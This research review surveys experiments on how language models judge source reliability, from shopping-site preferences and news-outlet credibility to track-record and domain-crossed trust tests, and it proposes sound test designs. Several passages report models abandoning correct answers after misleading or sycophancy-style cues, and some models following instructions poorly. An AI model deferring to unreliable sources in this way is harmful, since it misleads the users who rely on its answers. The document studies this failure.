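The 68% probably overstates the effect of the site's name. Song and colleagues worked out each agent's preferences from the same runs in which they counted the worse choices. If one site's listings were more attractive for a reason not covered by the list of requirements, such as clearer descriptions, that would raise both the site's preference score and the share of worse items chosen from it. The judge saw only the title and a short extract, so an item could also look worse because the extract left out a detail.

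A second experiment tested the effect of a site's name alone. The researchers took pairs of items that met the same requirements, one from a preferred site and one from an avoided site, and swapped only the sites' names. The preferred site's name raised an item's chance of selection by 19 to 65 percentage points in shopping, 9 to 21 for research papers and 3 to 24 for hotels. The name clearly affects the choice by itself, though much less for some models and tasks than for others.

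Part of the effect comes from agents using the shop's name to fill in missing facts. When a user had set a price limit and the extracts gave no price, some agents reasoned that the preferred shop usually had low prices. In a test of five models, the agents chose the preferred shop's item in 69 to 96% of pairs. Adding the same acceptable price to both extracts lowered that share by 3 to 28 percentage points. Guessing a price from a shop's name is sensible without better evidence, so a test of trust should supply every fact the choice depends on.

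Song and colleagues also showed how training could create such a habit. They trained three small models on pairs of products in which one invented shop had the better product 80% of the time. Afterwards, the models chose that shop's product in 70 to 75% of new pairs in which both products were equally good. With an even split in training, the figure stayed close to 50%.

#### Instructions to ignore the source

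Telling a model to disregard a source rarely works. In the AllSides experiment, telling models not to favour any outlet made little difference and sometimes strengthened the preference. In the test with missing prices, Song and colleagues told agents that a product's web address had no relation to its price, but the preferred shop's share rose or fell by only about a percentage point.

Instructions that gave the model another basis for choosing worked better. The same agents became 7 to 23 percentage points less likely to choose the preferred shop after reading that the other shop was usually cheap. In another experiment by Khan and colleagues, telling GPT-4.1-Nano to prioritise cost when choosing among Amazon sellers raised how often it chose the cheapest from 48% to 70%. Adding "ignore the source" to a prompt is therefore not a substitute for a run with the source removed.

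#### Repetition

Simple repetition can outweigh a source's label. Schuster and colleagues set a government agency, the models' most preferred type of source, against a social media account, their least preferred. When the researchers showed the account's table twice, all 13 models favoured the account. The second table was an exact copy from the same account, so it would add nothing for an ideal observer, but it shifted the models' preferences by an average of 30 percentage points.

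When the second table came from a different account, the shift was 34 points. When the researchers showed the table once and named both accounts above it, the shift was only 6 points. The models were responding mainly to the repeated text and hardly at all to the number of sources. The 34-point shift alone could have been reasonable, since two independent sources that are each right 75% of the time carry as much weight together as one that is right 90% of the time.

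Instructing the models to assess the sources and disregard simple repetition weakened the effect, but usually didn't restore the original order. Extra training worked better in Gemma-3-4B, the only model the researchers tried it on. The training and a prompt about credibility together cut the shift from 33 points to 7.

Real search results often repeat the same claim because websites copy one another. A model that favors reliable sources when a test shows each claim once may therefore stop favoring them in real use.

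### Misjudging a source or not using the judgment

If a model gives a poor source too much weight, it may have misjudged the source, or it may have judged it correctly but not used that judgment. Ashkinaze and colleagues tried to distinguish these two cases with Learn2Discern, a set of 4,248 questions with numerical answers. Some are trivia or real search queries. Others come from statistical records that a model is unlikely to have memorised, such as the number of pupils per teacher in Angola in 1984.

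The models answered each question before and after reading a figure attributed to a news site. The researchers made each figure by multiplying the true answer by a third, a half, one, two or three. They used 132 real news outlets, 22 from each combination of three levels of popularity and two levels of reliability, which kept popularity and reliability largely separate. The reliability scores came from the same composite of expert ratings that Yang and Menczer used.

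Across 13 models and about 670,000 trials, the size of a model's update had almost no relation to the outlet's reliability. The rank correlation ranged from 0.019 in Qwen2.5-14B to 0.06 in GPT-4o and GPT-4.1. Overall, update size had a correlation of 0.03 with the outlet's reliability and 0.07 with its popularity.

Larger and newer models were no better in this respect. GPT-5, the newest model tested, had a correlation of 0.032, about half of GPT-4o's. But it resisted false claims much better, keeping a correct first answer 92% of the time, compared with 58% for GPT-3.5 Turbo. A model can evidently become harder to mislead without getting better at identifying which sources are misleading.

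In one version of the test, the model had to rate the outlet's reliability from 0 to 1 before giving its second answer, which allowed three comparisons.

| Comparison, when the model rated the outlet first | Rank correlation |
|---|---|
| Expert score and the model's rating | 0.41 |
| The model's rating and the size of its update | 0.46 |
| Expert score and the size of the update | 0.089 |

Ashkinaze and colleagues conclude that the models misjudge outlets, since the first correlation is well below 1, and that they don't fully use the judgments they make, since the second is also well below 1. The misjudgment is about as bad as in Yang and Menczer's study.

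The second number is hard to interpret because it measures consistency that the prompt required. The instructions were to "update significantly" for highly reliable sources and "minimally" for less reliable ones, and the model had to write down its rating, then an explanation that started from that rating. A correlation of 0.46 therefore shows how well models follow those instructions, not how much their opinions of outlets guide them without such instructions.

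The model also rated the outlet after reading its claim. If an outlet says that a spider has 24 legs, the model may lower its rating of the outlet and not update toward the claim, which would produce a correlation between ratings and updates even if the outlet's name had no effect. The third row of the table fits this explanation. If expert scores were related to updates only through the models' ratings, the third correlation should be about 0.41 × 0.46, or 0.19, but it is less than half of that. Part of the shortfall may arise because the researchers calculated the first correlation from each outlet's combined ratings, which removes some of the noise in single ratings.

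A cleaner test would collect the ratings in separate conversations, before the model has seen any claim, and compare them with updates made under the plain prompt. Schuster et al. and Khan et al. both separated the two tasks in this way.

### Whether the near-zero correlation holds up

The finding that models hardly respond to reliability depends on several choices in the design, and some of them could hide a real response.

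#### Updates in different units

The correlation pools questions whose answers differ enormously in size. Ashkinaze and colleagues capped the most extreme 5% of updates at each end, but this doesn't put the remaining updates on a common scale.

If a model moved its first answer 25% of the way towards the worst outlet's figure and 75% of the way towards the best outlet's, with a steady rise in between, reliability would have a large effect on its answers. But the correlation would be only about 0.1 if the distance between the first answer and the claim typically varied by a factor of 20 from one question to the next. A measured correlation of 0.06 therefore doesn't look negligible.

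The researchers' other measure avoids the problem by comparing outlets only on the same question. The imaginary model would score a perfect 1 on it, while the real models scored 0.51 or 0.52, so their response to reliability is probably weak.

#### Ties

Ties pull that second score towards 0.5. They can arise when the model leaves its answers unchanged, and also when it adopts the same figure outright from both outlets. If nine pairs in ten were ties, a score of 0.52 would mean that the model favoured the more reliable outlet in 70% of the rest. That is a clear preference, but reliability would have made no difference in the tied pairs.

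#### Questions the model can already answer

In 28% of trials, the model's first answer was right and the model kept it. Keeping a right answer is correct whoever makes the claim, so these trials can't show whether a model distinguishes between sources. Including them lowers both measures. It would be better to report results separately for questions the model was unsure about.

#### Hearsay

In the main test the model has only the user's word for what the outlet said, and a cautious model might reasonably ignore it.

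Ashkinaze and colleagues' check for this used GPT-4.1-Mini and GPT-5-Mini, with 2,000 trials for each version of the prompt.

| Prompt | GPT-4.1-Mini | GPT-5-Mini |
|---|---|---|
| "The outlet said" | 0.029 | 0.023 |
| Verified by a web search | 0.037 | 0.014 |
| Shown as a search result | 0.034 | 0.002 |

None of these correlations differs significantly from zero, and the margins of error are about ±0.04. The check makes hearsay an unlikely explanation but doesn't completely rule it out, because the message still came from the user, who was now describing a search that the model hadn't made. Putting the claim into the output of a real search tool would settle the question.

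Ordinary caution about hearsay shouldn't produce a correlation near zero. If a model trusted better outlets more, halving its response to every quotation would leave the ranking of its updates unchanged. Caution would erase the ranking only if the model stopped updating altogether, and these models changed their answers in about half of all trials.

#### The number of outlets

The published margins of error, of about 0.01, treat every trial as independent. But reliability varies only between the 132 outlets, so a few unusual outlets could shift the result. This matters most for the gap between popularity (0.07) and reliability (0.03). Resampling the outlets as well as the questions would show whether the gap is likely to appear with a different set of news sites.

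Together, these checks suggest that when a prompt only mentions a news site, these 13 models seldom change their answer because the site is more reliable. It is still unclear how much of this happens because the models misjudge the sites and how much because they don't use their judgments when answering.

### What a familiar name carries with it

A real outlet's name brings several things to mind at once, and a model could respond to any of them.

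Popularity is the easiest to separate from reliability, because experimenters can choose famous outlets that are unreliable and obscure ones that are reliable, as Ashkinaze and colleagues did. Schuster and colleagues gave circulation figures to newspapers that don't exist. The models favoured those with higher circulation, even though they couldn't have read anything about them. Popularity may be a reasonable clue when there is no other, if widely read newspapers tend to be more careful. Relying on it is a fault when it outweighs better evidence about the same source.

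A model may fail to recognise a source even when the source is popular and reliable. In Khan and colleagues' tests, GPT-4.1-Nano preferred Associated Press Fact Check in 80% of comparisons when it saw the name, but in only 53% when it saw the organisation's X handle, @apfactcheck. The model probably didn't connect the handle with the name. Similarly, a model may respond weakly to reliability only because it knows too little about the less famous outlets. Restricting the analysis to outlets that the model can describe correctly would help to test this explanation.

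How often outlets appear in the training text doesn't seem to explain the preferences either. Khan and colleagues counted how often each outlet's name appeared together with the phrase "journalistic standards" in ten large collections of training text. Fox News had a high count but ranked low, while CNN and the BBC had lower counts but ranked high.

Political leaning is the hardest factor to separate from reliability. In Yang and Menczer's data, left-leaning American outlets tend to have higher expert scores, so a model that rated outlets higher only because they lean left would seem to track reliability. One remedy is to compare the model's ratings of outlets that have similar expert scores but different politics.

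Loru, Nudo and colleagues (2025), in *Decoding AI Judgment*, had three models read the homepages of 2,302 news sites and classify each site as reliable or unreliable. They compared the answers with those of NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites. Among the sites that NewsGuard considers reliable, all three models classified right-leaning ones as unreliable much more often than centrist or left-leaning ones. The models may have been reacting more to the topics and wording on the homepages than to the outlets' names. The comparison also assumes that NewsGuard's ratings are politically neutral.

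Even with these controls, one score per outlet can't show whether its reliability varies by subject, and Ashkinaze and colleagues acknowledge that credibility may depend on the claim. Models do take some account of the subject. When Khan and colleagues labelled papers with journal names, the models chose the *New England Journal of Medicine* in 96% of comparisons for health papers and 19% for computer vision papers. That could reflect a judgment about which subjects the journal is reliable on, or simply an association between its name and medicine.

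An experimenter can only reduce these overlaps when using real names, because nobody can change a newspaper's track record while leaving its fame and politics as they were. Invented sources allow more control, since the experimenter can write the record into the prompt and change it at will.

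## Testing trust based on information in the prompt

An experimenter can test trust with an invented source, such as a river forecaster called Ilse. The model has never read anything about her, so fame and politics can't affect the result. The experimenter can write her record into the prompt and calculate exactly how much trust it justifies.

There are three common ways to supply the record:

- *A stated percentage.* "Ilse's forecasts are correct 90% of the time."
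- *A summary of past results.* "Ilse was right in 18 of the last 20 weeks."
- *A full track record.* Twenty lines, each with one week's forecast and what the river did.

The percentage is the easiest to use, but it doesn't show how much evidence it is based on. With a uniform prior, 9 correct forecasts out of 10 justify an expected accuracy of 83%, while 900 out of 1,000 justify 90%. A summary preserves this difference if it includes the counts. Without them, as in "most of her forecasts were right", the experimenter has no exact answer to compare with the model's.

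Small changes in wording also change the assumptions a prompt requires. *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (2026) uses the sentence "This source has been correct on {p}% of previous questions", which requires the assumption that the new question resembles the old ones. Li and colleagues wrote that a source's reports were accurate on "independently checked previous forecasting tasks", so that there was less doubt about who had done the checking.

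The test is hardest when the prompt gives a source's full track record, because the model has to compare each forecast with its outcome, count the successes and apply the result to a new claim. The model can fail at any of these steps, so each needs a separate check. A track record is also closer to ordinary use, since an assistant that has dealt with a source for weeks has a history of its claims rather than an official accuracy percentage.

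### Stated percentages

*When Models Defer to Wrong Answers*, an audit from September 2026, tested the simplest version. The researchers took 1,000 multiple-choice questions in each of five languages and picked one wrong option per question. They added a sentence just before the final instruction, such as "A source that is correct 90% of the time chose option X." Four models had to reply with a single letter, without reasoning first.

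The audit's main measure, the "neutral-conditioned misleading cue adoption rate", is the conditioned rate described earlier. It is the share of initially correct answers that the model switched to the suggested wrong option.

| Model | Source right 20% of the time | 50% | 90% | "A subject expert" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-4-31B | 1.3% | 8.8% | 58.6% | 66.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 2.6% | 2.1% | 20.3% | 37.0% |
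| GPT-5.4 | 7.4% | 7.0% | 9.6% | 17.0% |
| Qwen3-32B | 27.3% | 28.2% | 25.9% | 37.0% |

Gemma responded strongly to the source's stated accuracy, while Claude responded only when that accuracy reached 90%. GPT and Qwen barely responded. Qwen's result is more worrying than GPT's because Qwen gave up a correct answer in more than a quarter of cases even when the source was right only 20% of the time.

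All four models followed "a subject expert" more often than a source with a stated accuracy of 90%, though the difference is clear only for Claude. The models may assume that experts are right more than 90% of the time, or the word "expert" may make them more likely to follow a source regardless of how accurate they think it is. An experimenter could test which explanation is right by stating the expert's accuracy too.

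The researchers warn that these figures show how much the models respond to the stated number, not whether that response is well calibrated. Even an ideal observer would sometimes switch to a wrong answer. Many of the questions have ten options. Suppose a model gives the right one a probability of 80% and divides the other 20% equally among the nine wrong ones. If a source is right with probability r and spreads its errors evenly across the wrong options, its endorsement multiplies an option's odds by 9r/(1 − r). For a source that is right 90% of the time, that factor is 81, which raises a wrong option from 2% to 65%, enough to make an ideal observer switch. With a 50% source, it would keep its original answer. Gemma's 58.6% could therefore be about right, and Claude's 20.3% could be too low. Checking this would require each model's confidence before the suggestion, which the audit didn't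 record.

The design has a gap because, by the same formula, none of the audit's sources was unreliable enough to count as evidence against what it said. On a ten-option question, guessing is right 10% of the time, so a source that is right 20% of the time is better than chance, and its endorsement should slightly more than double the odds of the option.

*Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* reports the same general trend with its wording about previous questions. Models followed a wrong answer more often as the source's stated accuracy rose. Answers that the prompt presented as the official output of a lookup tool influenced them particularly strongly. A test of stated accuracy should therefore make every source's answers appear to come through the same channel.

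### Full track records

Zhou, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Epistemic Context Learning*, gave models a history instead of a number. Each prompt contained five past questions, with answers to each from four other AI systems, called peers. The history didn't mark which answers were right, so the model had to judge from its own knowledge. In the harder version of the task, one peer was always right, and the other three gave wrong answers that a language model had written to look plausible.

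In the first step, the model sees only the history and writes a profile of the peers, covering how accurate each one has been. In the second, it sees the profile it wrote, the new question and the peers' new answers, but not the history. Withholding the new answers during the first step stops the model from choosing an answer and then rating whoever gave it highly.

The researchers also ran a "Flip" test to find out whether the profiles mattered. In this test, the peer with the good history gave a wrong answer and a peer with a bad history gave the right one, so a model that relies on the history should do worse. The table shows accuracy on 90 general-knowledge questions when the peers gave answers without reasoning and the model wrote its profile in its own words.

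| Model | Alone | Peers' answers, no history | With profiles | With profiles, after the flip |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 85.6% | 84.4% | 96.7% | 46.7% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 80.0% | 83.3% | 92.2% | 52.2% |
| GPT-5-mini | 80.0% | 84.4% | 85.6% | 81.1% |

Gemini and DeepSeek clearly used the profiles. After the flip, both scored far lower than they did alone, so they must have accepted wrong answers from the trusted peer on questions they could have answered correctly themselves.

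GPT-5-mini's results are harder to interpret. When asked to name the most reliable peer, it was right 99% of the time, yet the profiles raised its score by only one question and the flip lowered it by only four. Zhou and colleagues suggest that it checks the answers for itself, but it may instead make little use of its judgment of the peers. Testing it on questions that no model can answer from its own knowledge, such as how high the river in an invented village will be next week, would distinguish these explanations.

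The gains in the table combine two changes, since the comparison prompt had neither the history nor the two steps. An experiment with two small untrained models isolated the effect of the steps by providing the same history with and without them. On programming questions with two peers, working in two steps raised accuracy from 50% to 76% in Qwen 2.5-3B and from 38% to 64% in Llama 3.2-3B. Small models evidently don't always use the history in their prompt.

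Histories that don't mark which answers were correct also make poor results hard to interpret. On harder science questions, two small Qwen models named the reliable peer in only 40 to 53% of cases, where guessing would give 25%. They may be poor at judging peers, or they may not have known the answers to the past questions. Stating whether each past answer was correct would rule out the second explanation. The harder science test also had only 40 questions, so each one changes the score by 2.5 percentage points.

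### Document type and style

Web pages seldom come with a track record, and readers judge them partly by where they appear and how they are written. Ahdritz and Kleiman (2025) tested whether models do the same in *The SMeL Test*. They invented government agencies, crimes and natural disasters, and had GPT-4o write about each in the style of seven kinds of source, from *Encyclopaedia Britannica* to fan fiction and anonymous rants. Each document had a web address that matched its supposed source. Because the subjects were fictional, a model could learn a figure such as an agency's budget only from the documents.

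The prompts told the models to discard less trustworthy sources, and there were three tasks. In one, the only relevant document was unreliable, and the model was supposed to answer "I don't know". In another, a reliable and an unreliable document gave different figures. In the last, the model wrote a summary from both documents, and another model checked whether anything from the unreliable one had got in. These are the error rates when the unreliable document was fan fiction and the reliable one, where there was one, was *Britannica*:

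| Model | Fan fiction alone | Conflicting figures | Summary |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 99.8% | 24.3% | 29.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 71.3% | 6.7% | 6.7% |
| o3 | 99.8% | 2.8% | 48.7% |

The results for o3 show why one task isn't enough. When *Britannica* and the fan fiction conflicted, o3 almost always preferred *Britannica*, so it could tell them apart. But it repeated the fan fiction's figure when there was no alternative. That disobeyed the instructions, but it doesn't prove that o3 believed the story. A budget mentioned in a story is still more likely to be right than any other particular number, and a one-line answer leaves no room to add that the figure is probably made up. Asking for a credence would show how much o3 trusted the figure.

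Abstentions also complicate the conflict task, because they count as errors. Ahdritz and Kleiman repeated that task with real news stories, pairing Reuters articles with articles from unreliable sites and inserting a contradictory detail, such as the colour of someone's shirt. Gemini 2.5 Pro's error rate was 24%, but it answered "I don't know" in 22% of cases. When asked to explain, it typically recognised that Reuters was more trustworthy but still declined to choose.

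Models made more errors on these real articles than on the synthetic ones. The researchers suggest this is because the paired news stories were more alike in style, which would mean that writing style had helped the models in the synthetic test. The web address and the style always changed together in that test, so it can't show which one the models relied on. Swapping the addresses of the fan fiction and the encyclopedia article would separate the two effects. The models are from early 2025, so their error rates are weak evidence about current models, but the design still works.

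### Steps of a sound track-record test

Suppose the test uses three invented forecasters who each predict every week whether a river will rise. Out of 20 predictions, one has been right 18 times, one 10 times and one twice. Each step should run in a fresh conversation so that the model's answer to one question can't affect its answer to the next.

**Checking that the model can read the record.** The experimenter asks the model how many of each forecaster's claims were right and which forecaster has done better. Some pairs of forecasters should have equal records. Zhang and colleagues found that Qwen3.5-27B almost always identified the better of two unequal histories, but never gave the correct answer when they were equal. It could compare sources without having an accurate idea of either one.

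**Asking the model whom it would consult** shows whether it applies the record to a future question. It should choose only between forecasters that cost the same to consult. *Language models seek help despite guaranteed score losses in question answering* (2026) shows that models may ask for outside help even when the scoring rules guarantee that it will lower their score, so deciding to consult someone isn't by itself a sign of trust. Adding information about scores to the prompt also made the models' own answers less accurate, another reason to keep this step separate.

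**One test uses a new claim of the same kind.** The model reads that a forecaster expects the river to rise next Friday, then gives the probability that it will. Each forecaster should make the identical claim, because models accept some claims more readily than others, whatever the source. When Guo and colleagues attributed the same suggested answers to a friend and to a dog, the sizes of the resulting shifts correlated at 0.78 to 0.89 across questions. It also helps to include a few cases in which a trusted measurement shows whether the claim is true. Zhang and colleagues' better models were almost always right in such cases, which suggests that their other errors came from weighing the evidence and not from misunderstanding the task.

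The right answer has to follow from the prompt alone. *Provenance-Aware Belief Updating in Human-AI Feedback Loops* (2026) checks this with a simple program that reads the prompt and calculates the exact Bayesian credence. If such a program can't recover the answer, the experimenter has left necessary information out of the prompt.

**The test should include a source that is usually wrong.** If a forecaster who has been right 2 times out of 20 says that the river will rise, an ideal observer's credence that it will rise falls from 50% to 14%. A model that gives every source some trust will raise its credence, and one that ignores bad sources will stay at 50%. Only a model that tracks reliability should treat her forecast as evidence that the river won't rise.

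This works well only if the question has two possible answers. If a source has been wrong 20 times out of 20 on yes-or-no questions, her endorsement should lower credence in an answer from 50% to about 5%. With ten options and the same record, it should lower credence from 10% to about 5%, and noise could easily hide a change that small.

The model's credence might also fall because it is reacting to all the failures listed next to her name. To rule this out, the experimenter can also have her predict that the river will *not* rise. A model that tracks her reliability should then become more confident that the river will rise, reaching 86%, whereas a model reacting to the negative words would become less confident again. The experimenter can also ask how many of her next 20 forecasts the model expects to be right. If the answer is ten, the model is treating her as a guesser who has had bad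 luck, and ignoring her forecasts is consistent with that view.

Few experiments test whether a model can treat a bad source's answer as evidence against that answer, and this remains largely untested in large models. The weakest sources in Zhang and colleagues' study and in Guan's river village were right half the time. Zhou and colleagues included peers who were always wrong, but a model could succeed by following the one who was always right. Guo and colleagues' two very small models moved *towards* the suggestion even when the source's stated accuracy was 0%. A small shift remained when the hint came from an openly malicious person, and explicit warnings not to trust a quoted passage reduced its effect without removing it.

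### Shortcuts that look like trust

A model can favour the better source without using the record. It might copy the most recent answer, follow the majority, or give an answer because the prompt mentions it.

A model that *copies the latest answer* will seem to trust the better source if that source tends to come last. In Ahdritz and Kleiman's conflict task, GPT-4o was about 22 percentage points less accurate when the Wikipedia document came before the Reddit one than when it came after. Llama 3.3 70B was about 19 points more accurate with the Wikipedia document first. Experimenters can detect this effect with the usual check of testing both orders. They should also shuffle the track record, in case the model uses only the last few results.

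*When Does Belief-Based Agent Memory Help?* (2026) shows how a test can miss this shortcut. The researchers gave simple programs a series of contradictory reports about a fact that could change. When every report carried the same reliability, a rule that kept the latest value scored 73.5%, and a Bayesian rule that weighed the reports scored 67.1%. When reliability varied and matched the sources' true quality, the Bayesian rule scored 100%, compared with 74.3% for keeping the latest value and 48.2% for choosing the most frequent value. A test must include sources of clearly different quality to distinguish these strategies.

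*Following the majority* looks like trust if the good sources usually agree with each other. A test can control for this by setting one good forecaster against several poor ones. If she has been right 18 times out of 20, and three others who disagree with her have each been right 10 times out of 20, their forecasts add no information, and an ideal observer should still give hers an 86% chance of being right. A model that follows the majority will side with the other three.

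Extra reports should count when they rest on separate observations. Two such reports from the forecaster who was correct 18 times out of 20 should together multiply the odds by about 32, compared with 40 for one report each from two forecasters with that record. The factor is smaller for the single forecaster because both of her reports depend on the same uncertain estimate of her reliability.

*Obeying an implied instruction* is the hardest to spot. If a model has already answered and the next message contains someone else's answer and a question about whether the model wants to change its own, the question suggests that something is wrong. *Position Matters More Than Channel* (2026) uses a deleted-advice control, which removes only the advice and keeps the request to keep or change the answer, so any changes the model still makes come from the request.

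That control doesn't detect whether a model treats advice as an order. Testing the model with the forecaster who has been right 10 times out of 20 does, because her claims carry no information and an ideal observer would ignore them. If the model moves 15 points towards whatever she says, then 15 of the points it moves for a better forecaster may have nothing to do with that forecaster's record.

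## Testing trust that is limited to one domain

Each forecaster in those tests had a single record on a single subject, so a model that gave every source one overall score could have passed all the checks. The village forecaster who is good on rivers and bad on medicine would identify such a model. But a model that believes her about the river and doubts her about goose fat may just find goose fat implausible, whoever recommends it.

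### The crossed design

A second source with the opposite strengths closes the loophole.

| | Rivers | Medicine | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source A | 18 of 20 correct | 10 of 20 correct | 28 of 40 |
| Source B | 10 of 20 correct | 18 of 20 correct | 28 of 40 |

Both sources have the same total, so a model that keeps one overall score per source should treat them alike. An experimenter can put these records in the prompt or, with more work, train them into the model. Each source then endorses the same new river and medical claims, one endorsement per prompt, and the model gives the probability that each claim is true.

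The result to calculate is the *interaction*, which is the source contrast on rivers minus the source contrast on medicine:

interaction = (A − B on rivers) − (A − B on medicine)

In an invented example, a model gives the river claims a credence of 82% when A endorses them and 55% when B does. It gives the medical claims 54% when A endorses them and 80% when B does. A's endorsement therefore raises credence by 27 points more than B's on rivers and 26 points less on medicine, so the interaction is 53 points. The table compares this model with three others, and every claim starts at a credence of 50%.

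| | Rivers, A | Rivers, B | Medicine, A | Medicine, B | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invented model | 82% | 55% | 54% | 80% | 53 |
| Ideal observer with separate records | 86% | 50% | 50% | 86% | 73 |
| One overall score per source | 69% | 69% | 69% | 69% | 0 |
| Preference for A on everything | 75% | 60% | 75% | 60% | 0 |

The subtraction removes effects that don't depend on the match between source and subject. If a model favours A because A comes first in the prompt, that preference adds the same amount to both contrasts. If a model has lower credence in medical claims generally, this applies whether they come from A or B.

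A score below 73 may be reasonable. The ideal observer in the table assumes that a source's results on medicine are no evidence of its reliability on rivers, but someone who is careful about one may also be careful about the other. Suppose an observer counts each result from the other domain as a sixth of a result. This observer gives a river claim from A (18 + 10/6 + 1) / (20 + 20/6 + 2), or 82%, and the same claim from B 55%. The invented model gives the same figures, so its 53 points could come from a sensible assumption about people rather than from a weak response to the records.

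For the same reason, any write-up should report the four credences with the interaction. A model that answered 76%, 50%, 50% and 77% would also score 53, but its answers would suggest that it responds only weakly to each record, without mixing them.

Equal totals are less useful if the model can only choose between sources, because a model with one score per source would have no basis for choosing and would probably fall back on the order of the options. It's better for A to be right 18 times out of 20 on rivers and 6 out of 20 on medicine, and for B to be right 14 times out of 20 on each. A is then more reliable on rivers but less reliable overall, so on a river question, a model that scores sources by domain should choose A, and a model with one score per source should choose B.

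### Controls for a crossed test

*New claims should share no wording with the record.* Otherwise a model can find the lines of the record that look most like the new claim and copy their success rate, without treating rivers as a subject. A model could do this in the check on new river forecasts in Guan's village, because six of the seven forecasts repeat a question from the log almost word for word. Guan also tested eleven other claims about the river, such as whether the ford was deeper before the villagers built the bridge. On these claims, Claude Haiku 4.5, DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen3.5-27B still gave the better forecaster 19 to 25 points more than the worse one. Llama-3.3-70B's contrast fell from 15.5 points on new forecasts to −1.4 on the other claims. It may have been matching words, or it may have treated "river forecasts" as a much narrower subject than "the river".

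Claims that share no wording with the record can also be harder to assign to a domain. The experimenter can ask the model in a separate conversation whether each claim is about rivers or medicine, and can then drop any claim the model misclassifies.

*Claims in both domains should be equally plausible when nobody endorses them*, ideally near 50%, so that ratings have room to rise or fall. The experimenter has to check this on every model tested. Guan had planned to keep only pairs of claims that two of the models rated between 20% and 80%, but the claims about spirits all started far lower, and the comparison could not be made without them.

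*A third domain with no record, such as car repair, measures carry-over*, the extent to which trust earned on one subject affects belief on another. The test has to compare A and B with a newcomer, C, who has no record on anything, because A and B have equal totals and any carry-over should raise both by the same amount. The observer who counts each outside result as a sixth of a result would give a car repair claim 65% if it came from A or B and 50% if it came from C. An observer who keeps the records separate would give it 50% from all three. If A and B do differ, the model may treat car repair as closer to one of their specialities.

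Estimating the interaction also takes more data than estimating a simple contrast. The interaction combines four averages, so if each has a margin of error of 5 points and their errors are independent, the interaction has a margin of error of 10 points.

### A river record applied to hidden causes

Guan's village has records in only one domain, the river, rather than crossed records. The experiment tests how far a model extends trust based on those records to other domains. Each week, two forecasters, Oren and Teo, predict whether the water will reach the mill step, cover the footpath and so on. After reading the log, a model judges one man's explanation of some event in the village.

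The explanations come in eight pairs, each with one natural and one spiritual cause. In one pair, the summer fever either starts in the goat pens or comes from the spirits of the burial ground. The prompt never gives the true cause, so the models can't be right or wrong about it. The test only shows whether the river record changes what they believe.

| Model | Spiritual claim with no endorser | New river forecasts | Natural causes | Spiritual causes |
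|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 3.7% | 29.8 | 24.5 | 0.3 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 4.9% | 37.8 | 22.7 | −0.1 |
| GPT-5 | 5.1% | 19.3 | 20.2 | 3.5 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 7.0% | 29.2 | 30.3 | 5.8 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 0.0% | 41.1 | 18.2 | 1.9 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.3% | 15.5 | 3.3 | 0.0 |

The last three columns show source contrasts in points. Five models applied the river record to natural causes, with contrasts of 18 to 30 points, but hardly applied it to spiritual causes, with contrasts of −0.1 to 5.8 points. Llama applied it to almost nothing.

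Someone who reads rivers well has no obvious knowledge of orchard blight or sick cattle, and two of the eight natural claims, about the fever and a winter cough, are medical. Yet GPT-5 and DeepSeek gave the better forecaster as much extra credit on these subjects as on the river. An observer who treated rivers and medicine as separate domains would have given him no extra credit on the medical claims. The models distinguished natural claims from spiritual ones but trusted him broadly on the natural ones, which suggests that they did not judge the limits of his expertise well.

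### Disbelief in the claim

The contrasts for spiritual causes may be small because the models treated the river record as irrelevant, or because they assign such a low probability to spirits that no one's testimony would change it.

Under the odds formula, if the better forecaster's river record carried over in full, its factor of 19/3 would raise a claim from 5% to about 25%. The other forecaster's endorsement would leave the claim at 5%, so the contrast would be 20 points. Sonnet started at 4.9% and showed no contrast, so its disbelief can't fully explain the lack of contrast. By the same calculation, Haiku could have shown a contrast of about 16 points and DeepSeek about 25.

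Qwen's result is uninformative because its baseline was 0%, and multiplying odds of zero by any factor still gives zero. Llama's result is nearly uninformative, because full carry-over would have raised its baseline from 0.3% to only about 2%.

GPT-5 misread the log, so its trust should be judged against its own count of the better forecaster's record. When Guan asked how often that forecaster had been right, GPT-5's average answer was 14.25 weeks instead of 18. That record would justify raising credence in a new forecast from 50% to 69%, a contrast of 19 points with a source who guesses. GPT-5's actual contrast was 19.3 points. Full carry-over to a spiritual claim that started at 5.1% would add only about 6 points. GPT-5 added 3.5, so the main test doesn't show a clear limit on its trust.

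Guan's extra questions about the real world avoid the floor effect. Five models judged six religious claims, such as that God answers prayer, which they rated at 27% to 45% with no endorser. If trust in the better forecaster had carried over fully, his endorsement would have added about 40 points, or about 20 in GPT-5, based on its own count of the weeks forecast correctly. Compared with the other forecaster's endorsement, his changed the ratings by 3.8 points in Haiku, −4.4 in Qwen, −2.1 in Llama, 10.7 in GPT-5 and 31.5 in DeepSeek. DeepSeek therefore gave river forecasts considerable weight on questions about God and the afterlife, although it had given them little on questions about the village's own spirits.

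#### A village where spirits exist

Guan also raised the baseline directly by telling the models that they had lived in the village all their lives and that everyone there knows the river, the mill and the burial ground have spirits.

| Model, as a resident | Natural claim, no endorser | Spiritual claim, no endorser | Contrast, natural | Contrast, spiritual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 38.9% | 29.3% | 25.0 | 4.6 |
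| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 52.5% | 45.8% | 26.2 | 5.9 |
| GPT-5 | 42.9% | 31.6% | 25.9 | 9.2 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 63.9% | 62.2% | 13.1 | 4.8 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 35.2% | 26.1% | 14.8 | 18.4 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 39.7% | 62.8% | −0.6 | 4.4 |

For Haiku, Sonnet and GPT-5, the gap between natural and spiritual causes remained even though the spiritual claims now had plenty of room to rise. DeepSeek showed a smaller gap in the same direction. Disbelief therefore doesn't explain the gap in these four models. For Qwen, the gap disappeared, as expected if a floor had caused it in the main test. But Qwen had made no use of the same record on real religious claims that started at 27%. Qwen may treat a villager as able to know about the village's spirits but not about God, which would explain both results. Llama again made almost no use of the record, so its results are inconclusive.

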